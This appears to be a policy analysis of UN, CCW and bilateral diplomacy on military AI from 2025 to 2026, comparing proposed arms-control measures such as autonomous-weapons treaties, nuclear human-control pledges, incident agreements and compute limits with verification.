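On 6 November 2025, the American delegation told the First Committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript that may contain errors. The delegation feared that the resolution would lead to centralised control over the technology and over American forces, and would hold back innovation. It also denied that international human rights law was relevant.

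The objection was a large one to make to a three-day meeting that could make no decisions. The delegation was mainly worried about what might come next, and the sponsors had given it some reason for this by describing a "step by step" approach without a fixed end point. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the vote with Trump's call to win a race for global dominance in AI. The connection is plausible, but the delegation mentioned neither a race nor China when it explained its vote. A government with no rival could have given the same speech because it disliked UN regulation in general.

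Russia had voted against the 2024 resolution too, and its objections were more detailed. It said that "responsible use" was a Western idea with criteria not found in humanitarian law, such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy". It thought the draft exaggerated the risks of AI, which it said might reduce errors in the use of weapons. It also thought the draft gave too much weight to human rights and to summits that not every state could attend. Finally, it objected to the cost of the Geneva talks, saying states could discuss the subject free of charge in the UN Disarmament Commission. The UN secretariat's estimates for the talks add up to $77,600.

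Russia probably cared more about the choice of forum than about the cost. The Disarmament Commission decides by consensus, so Russia could block any recommendation there. Belarus wanted to leave the subject to the same commission and to the Geneva experts on autonomous weapons, who also need consensus. But Belarus made a fair point that the draft didn't define its main terms.

Several states voted for the military AI resolution, which called for a meeting, but objected to parts of it in ways that would put them on different sides in a negotiation about rules. India rejected any obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. Mexico objected to the term "responsible use" because states had never agreed on what it meant, and it regretted the resistance to clear language on human control. Egypt also wanted stronger language on control and thought the text gave the opportunities of AI the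 same weight as its dangers.

### The meetings of 2026

The Geneva talks took place from 15 to 17 June, and the United States did not attend. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), experts told the participants about systems including Maven, which American forces had just used in Iran. Many participants warned that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and could cause escalation and civilian deaths. They considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge. Russia opposed anything binding. The participants reached no consensus on what to do, but largely agreed that they should keep talking.

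*AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes these discussions as a new forum for international norms. The meeting could not adopt a text, but UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had a mandate to send the First Committee a written factual summary. The meeting's main contribution was to let states discuss target-selection software at the UN in a setting that the General Assembly had created for military AI as a whole.

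In early September, the parties to the CCW agreed overnight on a document that could lead to rules on autonomous weapons. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Netherlands, whose diplomat chaired the group, welcomed it as a significant breakthrough. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), published three weeks later, cites a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours of the talks rewriting the text and removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. Both accounts may be accurate, since a group that needs everyone's consent can often get it by deleting the text that some members reject.

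On 30 October the First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, which sounds more permanent than the informal exchanges in June, though still well short of negotiations. A resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty.

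The CCW Review Conference then had to decide what would follow the expert group's expiring mandate. It ended in Geneva on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. About 100 countries had backed a move towards regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) notes that the result left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. In Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a diplomat blamed the military powers for imposing many obstacles.

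News agencies disagreed about how much the conference had achieved. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported progress towards an agreement, while *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) stressed the lack of a firm commitment. The new mandate's wording allows both readings. The old mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", so a mandate to elaborate the instrument itself is a small step forward. But states that wanted a treaty had asked for a mandate to negotiate one, and a government that opposes a treaty can say it never agreed to negotiate one. In 2023 Guterres called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023), a deadline they will now miss by at least two years.

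Even an excellent instrument in 2028 would leave the officer with the target list dependent on the structured dialogue.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also discussed military AI directly with each other. Their officials held a first meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology.

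On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This was the first time the two leaders had made such a statement together, and both governments published it. The part on human control covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the software that detects an attack or drafts a president's options.

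Neither side gave up much by making the statement, since neither was known to want a machine to launch its missiles. In a stag hunt, if a rival would make the same promise whatever it intended, the promise should hardly raise a state's confidence that the rival will hold back. The talks that led to the statement may have been more useful than the text, because officials who have discussed a false alarm in advance have a better idea whom to call during one.

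If the broader of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's two accounts is right, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to extend the Lima statement's principle from nuclear weapons to military AI in general. Their agreement is much less secure than the Lima statement because it has no agreed text and the public version comes mostly from one side.

The week Bessent announced this agreement, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding measures on weapons that choose their own targets. The two positions are compatible if the administration objects to treaties and to the UN but not to the principle of human involvement. The American delegation had said in 2025 that it welcomed engagement outside the UN, but three months later the United States declined to sign the declaration of REAIM, which is also outside the UN. The administration seems to prefer informal understandings with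 one rival at a time, which it can interpret as it likes.

### Whether separate forums have helped

Separate forums have helped get military AI onto the agenda. The Hague summit led its hosts to propose a UN resolution, which produced a report. The report led to the June meeting, and a promise of structured dialogue followed, all in less than four years. The expert group on autonomous weapons has worked since 2017 and still has no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

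New forums have also brought in people and subjects that the older talks left out. Ninety-six states joined informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, where they could discuss police use of such weapons and their spread to armed groups. The CCW talks in Geneva, where some countries have no diplomats, concentrate on the law of armed conflict. The consultations led to no decision, but Russia was unfair to dismiss them as a few states repeating familiar positions, since about half the UN's members attended.

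Getting commitments has been much harder, and having several forums makes them easier to avoid. China supported the first REAIM text but not the next two, and says the UN should lead. The United States says it prefers to work outside the UN. Russia recommends bodies where it has a veto. Each of these states can refuse a text in one forum while claiming to support discussion in another.

A single forum would not necessarily have done better. The CCW was in effect the only forum for many years, and the same governments avoided commitments there by withholding consensus. The United States probably would not have signed in A Coruña even if the UN had not also been discussing military AI. Having several forums gives reluctant states better excuses, but their reluctance has other causes, including the wish to keep using systems they already have.

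The General Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of the United States and Russia, as it did three times on 1 December 2025, but it cannot oblige either country to follow it. A consensus forum would bind its most powerful members only if they agreed, and so far they haven't. States that want rules must therefore either accept a weaker text to win the support of the main military powers or adopt a stronger one without them.

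The UN has had more trouble agreeing on civilian AI. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Both the United States and the European Union objected. The military texts have probably kept their majority because their sponsors asked for very little, rather than because governments agree more about AI in war than about AI for development.

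### What votes cannot reveal

Small changes in the totals often reflect attendance. In November 2025 the First Committee approved the resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Less than four weeks later the full Assembly adopted it with 164 in favour. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that support had grown the year before from 161 votes in the committee to 166 in the Assembly, after five states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted in favour. The committee's 163 votes in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that support grew after 2025. The totals also don't reflect the importance of each vote, since an American change from yes to no lowers the count by only one but matters far more than seven extra votes.

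The 167 states that supported the military AI resolution were 94 per cent of those that voted or abstained. But the United States, Russia and Israel, which together account for more than two-fifths of the world's military spending, all voted against it. They are also three of the four countries whose use of AI in recent wars is best documented. The fourth, Ukraine, co-sponsored the resolution.

Votes also do not reliably show what states do in practice. Britain co-sponsored the same resolution while building its digital targeting web. The United States voted against it, although its directive on autonomous weapons sets out more detailed procedures than many of the resolution's supporters have published.

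## Arms-control proposals and the record of earlier treaties

Proposed agreements on military AI would limit weapons, the software that suggests targets, the use of AI in nuclear command, the behaviour of rival drones and ships when they meet, or the chips used to train the largest models. Of these, only the proposal on weapons has a text that diplomats have negotiated word by word.

### A two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons

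A two-tier treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Under the version in the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, states would ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and limit the targets, area, duration and scale of attacks by all others. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the Geneva text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

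The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft would ban weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise impossible to use lawfully. It would also ban any use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. For other autonomous weapons, states should make sure that a person can switch the weapon off in time or that it disables itself. The weapon should also not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement. For example, a munition sent to find missile launchers for two hours could not, on its own, extend its patrol to a third hour or learn during the flight to treat fuel tankers as launchers.

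The bans in this draft add little to existing law, since a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal. The ICRC wants to add a new prohibition, on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The 1997 landmine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine in almost the same words. The ICRC's main reason is that a weapon might not recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks for a further ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The December draft calls for such control but does not prohibit weapons without it.

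By December 2025, diplomats had also dropped a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable. They restored it in the July 2026 draft and reportedly removed it again in the last hours of the September talks. Without it, a ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to apply.

In a United Nations transcript from September, Russia objects that existing law is sufficient, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria replied at the same meeting that separate national interpretations would weaken the law. Russia may be right that some autonomous weapons will be more accurate than soldiers, but a two-tier treaty would still allow most of them.

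Turkey, which opposes a binding treaty, raised a different objection. According to another United Nations transcript, it told the group that the agreed text should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. The draft does not provide for inspections in any case. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, supports new rules but said they must assure states "that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). A treaty without inspections gives no such assurance. Supporters of such a treaty can reply that the law of war has rarely depended on inspections, and that an army usually loses little by sparing people it had no right to attack, even if its enemy does not do the same.

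### Rules for target lists

No government has published a draft treaty on decision support in targeting. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the closest substitutes, a test for deciding which systems need extra oversight. A system qualifies if it depends on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain, and if that learning contributes to decisions or advice on using lethal force, whether or not a person supervises the system.

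The officer's list of 40 suggested targets would meet this test, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues name Lavender and Project Maven as examples. A landmine would not, because it doesn't learn. Neither would a program that scored people by rules an analyst had written by hand, such as five points for changing phones, even though an officer might trust it just as much. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the systems that meet the test "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems". Diplomats who have spent years agreeing that a weapon must engage a target would probably resist that label.

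Existing pledges cover target lists in principle. The 2023 Political Declaration calls for transparent documentation, rigorous testing throughout a system's life, and safeguards against failure. Its supporters have set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. But *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) finds that efforts to govern military AI consistently omit how to implement them. A more useful rule would require a recent check of each target and a record of its source.

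Armies can object that such checks take time, which matters when the target is a gun firing at their soldiers. A rule could exempt such targets and still cover a building that has been on a target list for ten years, where delay is a poor objection. Armies can also object that a rival could never confirm that they were keeping the records, but the main users would be the army's own investigators and courts, who need the records after a bad strike whatever the rival does.

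### Human decisions on nuclear use

The simplest proposal is a promise that humans, rather than AI, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi made a version of this promise in Lima. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

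Critics usually object that a promise to keep people in charge is easy to make and that nobody can check it. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz partly answer this objection in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They suggest that each state has an interest in its adversary keeping people in charge, because a machine might pursue military goals without any human compassion. A government that accepts this has a reason to show its rival how its own procedures work.

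The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to fire may also be too narrow. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov's job was to report attacks, and other people would have decided whether to fire back, so a promise that covered only that decision would have let the Soviet Union replace him with a program. A better rule would also require a person, and preferably a second kind of sensor, to confirm a warning before it reached the leader. Confirmation would use up some of the few minutes available, but there is no benefit in receiving a false warning sooner.

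### Hotlines and encounters between autonomous craft

In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous craft as a confidence-building measure. They modelled it on one that the American and Soviet navies signed in 1972 after a series of collisions and near misses. The 1972 agreement required crews to keep their distance, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks, and the two navies met every year to discuss violations. A version for autonomous craft could set distances and rights of way, and require a signal showing that no one is on board.

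In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's remote crew had to bring it down in the water. An autonomous drone with orders to defend itself might have fired on the fighter. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give a similar example of a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack.

However, a state may not want to reveal how its craft behave. If a navy announces that its drone boats turn away at 500 metres, a rival can force them off course by approaching them. The agreement could partly avoid this problem by applying only in peacetime and giving both sides the same rules.

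Hotlines also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even when a call is answered, it might be less reassuring if it concerns an autonomous craft rather than a pilot. Fujimoto and Benz point out that a state may be unable to explain why its AI caused an accident, or to promise that it won't happen again. They therefore want states to agree on how to communicate about such accidents before deploying AI weapons.

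### Limits on the largest models

The most ambitious proposal concerns the race to superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone.

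The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Owners of existing models could keep using them. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations.

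An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would reach the treaty's lower limit in two weeks and the upper one in about four years. But an ordinary program for recognising vehicles might need only 10²⁰ calculations, which the same chips could finish in an afternoon. The treaty would therefore do little to slow an army that wanted better target lists. It would affect armed forces mainly through their data centres, since inspectors would need access to any large group of chips, including those on classified networks.

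Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also say the political will does not yet exist. But they argue that racing is more dangerous, and that an American pause alone might gain only six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their argument depends on their estimate of the danger, so a government that expects superintelligence to be controllable has little reason to accept these drawbacks. The coalition could also disrupt projects outside it, which would bring back the risk of war that comes with deterrence by sabotage.

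Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting compute only for military systems, hypothesizing that compute predicts danger better there than in AI generally. This seems doubtful for targeting, where a small model can do great harm. An army could also get around the limit by using a model that a civilian company had trained.

### Checking software and counting chips

To verify a missile treaty, each side declares how many missiles it has and where they are, and inspectors visit to count them. If a permitted missile looks like a banned one, the inspectors measure something that differs. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they used neutron detectors to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Each side also uses satellites to search for undeclared missiles. Since a missile takes months to build, inspectors who come a few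 times a year will probably notice any large change.

For loitering munitions, this procedure works only for counting. The same airframe may wait for an operator's approval or attack by itself, depending on its software. If the army let an inspector examine the software, the inspector could check it against the declared version by calculating a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. But a technician could load a different version that night in ten minutes. Sealing the munition against updates would prevent this, but the army could not then correct faults or respond to new jammers.

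Reading the software may not reveal what it will attack, either. A program that has learned to recognise vehicles consists largely of millions of numbers. Researchers are trying to interpret these numbers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the existing methods do not yet give conclusive evidence.

An alternative is to check attacks afterwards. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each engagement, including the operator's commands, and give its hash to a treaty organisation. If someone later questioned a strike, the army could produce the record, and the hash would prove that nobody had changed it. An army could still leave out an attack or falsify the record before hashing it, but the scheme would make lying harder. The same method could work for target lists.

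Data centres are much easier to inspect because they are large, use a lot of power and contain chips from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying limits on compute. It divides the work into controlling known chips, making sure new chips enter monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control the known chips, because someone can cut the power as a last resort. They think new chips are manageable too, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors and only three companies make the high-speed memory those processors need.

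The search for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcing the proposed treaty to fail. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site just under that size could exceed the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ calculations in two or three days. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but had located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. It was looking only for large sites and using public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

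Recent technical work deals mostly with chips that inspectors already know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes automated checks that monitored chips run only methods that are already known or irrelevant to the most advanced AI, but acknowledges that these checks cannot reach secret data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole data centre and the outside world, which would not require a processor that both sides trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspection of military production sites would take two to four years to prepare.

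| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at declared sites | The chips are where their owner says | Usable now, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Satellite images | Nobody is hiding a very large data centre | Usable now above about 10 megawatts |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | The owner described the run honestly | Under research |
| Monitoring a data centre's outside connection | What went in and out matches the owner's account | Under research |
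| Inspecting military production sites | An army is not making certain very powerful weapons | Two to four years |
| Audits designed to catch active deception | The owner is not fooling the inspectors | Not yet feasible |

None of the methods for chips would show whether a data centre was doing military work, because the same chips can forecast harvests and rank targets. An inspector might find drone video in the training data, but an army is unlikely to show foreign inspectors what its drones can see. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show it where to attack.

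### Why some earlier treaties worked

Scholars who compare arms-control agreements usually consider how useful the weapon is, how easily states can verify each other's compliance, how many states must take part, and how clearly the agreement separates what it allows from what it forbids. Scharre and Megan Lamberth applied similar conditions to AI in a 2022 report for CNAS. They also considered how horrible people find a weapon. Public horror probably does more to support a ban on killer robots than a limit on chips.

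A banned weapon's military value matters most when states face a renewed threat. The ICRC's favourite precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons came into wide use. That ban has held well, but armies had little need for the lasers because they could already shoot enemy soldiers. Landmines are more useful. Over 160 states joined the 1997 treaty against them, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and several European members have since left over threats from Russia, as ThePrint noted. Autonomous drones are closer to landmines in military value, because armies short of soldiers want them badly.

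The nuclear treaties were shaped by what each side could verify. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to detect underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. In 1972 they limited missile launchers, which they could count by satellite, and then put more warheads on each missile. A treaty limiting the number of chips would have a similar weakness, since states could look for ways to get more out of each chip.

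The treaties on chemical and biological weapons offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison of arms control with and without inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate, which has confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no state has ever used its right under the chemical treaty to demand a surprise inspection. Syria also used chemical weapons after joining. Fujimoto and Benz blame the lack of biological inspections on the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills, and the many peaceful uses of the same work. These obstacles apply at least as strongly to AI.

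Arms-control agreements among a few parties are easier to reach but do not necessarily last. In 1922, five powers agreed to limit their battleships. They did so without inspections because battleships are hard to hide. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed two years later. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, had only two parties and expired in February 2026.

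The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" is a much simpler rule than "some gas". The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set a partial limit, capping the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built many cruisers just under the cap, much as Nvidia later designed chips to fit export rules. The Geneva draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement" is vaguer than any tonnage limit.

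### How the proposals compare

The ratings in the table are judgements, and "good" means that the condition favours an agreement. The first two rows separate the ICRC's proposed ban from the rules for other autonomous weapons.

| Proposal | Military value given up | Ease of checking | Parties needed | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Mixed: some armies want them against infantry | Poor | Mixed: helps even if some stay out | Good |
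| Limits on other autonomous weapons | Mixed: armies keep most uses | Poor | Mixed | Poor |
| Rules for target lists | Mixed: some loss of speed | Poor from outside, better with records | Good: a state can start alone | Mixed |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Good: no known wish to give it up | Poor | Good: nine states | Good for launch, poor for warning |
| Hotlines and rules for encounters | Good: no weapons given up | Good: each side sees how the other behaves | Good: two are enough | Good |
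| Limits on training and chips | Poor: the leader gives up its lead | Mixed: large sites only | Mixed: two to start, nearly all later | Good, until training methods improve |

Rules for encounters score best in the table, partly because they restrain so little. A state could follow all of them while doubling its fleet of armed drones. Limits on compute would restrain states far more, and they score about as well as the rules on autonomous weapons, mainly because chips are physical objects. But the table gives all conditions equal weight, and a leading state's unwillingness to give up its lead could by itself prevent an agreement.

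The record behind these ratings is thin. Four conditions, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, more than the number of treaties compared. Several of those treaties had the same two parties, so they are hardly independent. Scholars have also paid more attention to agreements that states signed than to failed attempts, such as the rules on aerial bombing that lawyers drafted in The Hague in 1923. Hindsight affects the ratings too. People now think blinding lasers had little military value, but they might think otherwise if an army had used them successfully in 1996.

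The proposals also need different arguments. The case for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for rules on target lists, can rest on humanitarian law alone. A wounded soldier deserves protection whether or not two states are in an arms race, and an army with no rival should still identify a building before bombing it. Talk of a race may even weaken these proposals by making them sound like concessions to an enemy.

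The argument for limits on compute depends on there being a race, because a state that limited its compute alone would gain little safety if others continued. The arguments for nuclear promises and rules for encounters depend on a race only in part. Rival forces might misread each other even if neither side is buying anything new, but a race would make both measures more urgent, since each side would have less time to test its warning software and more drones near the other's ships.
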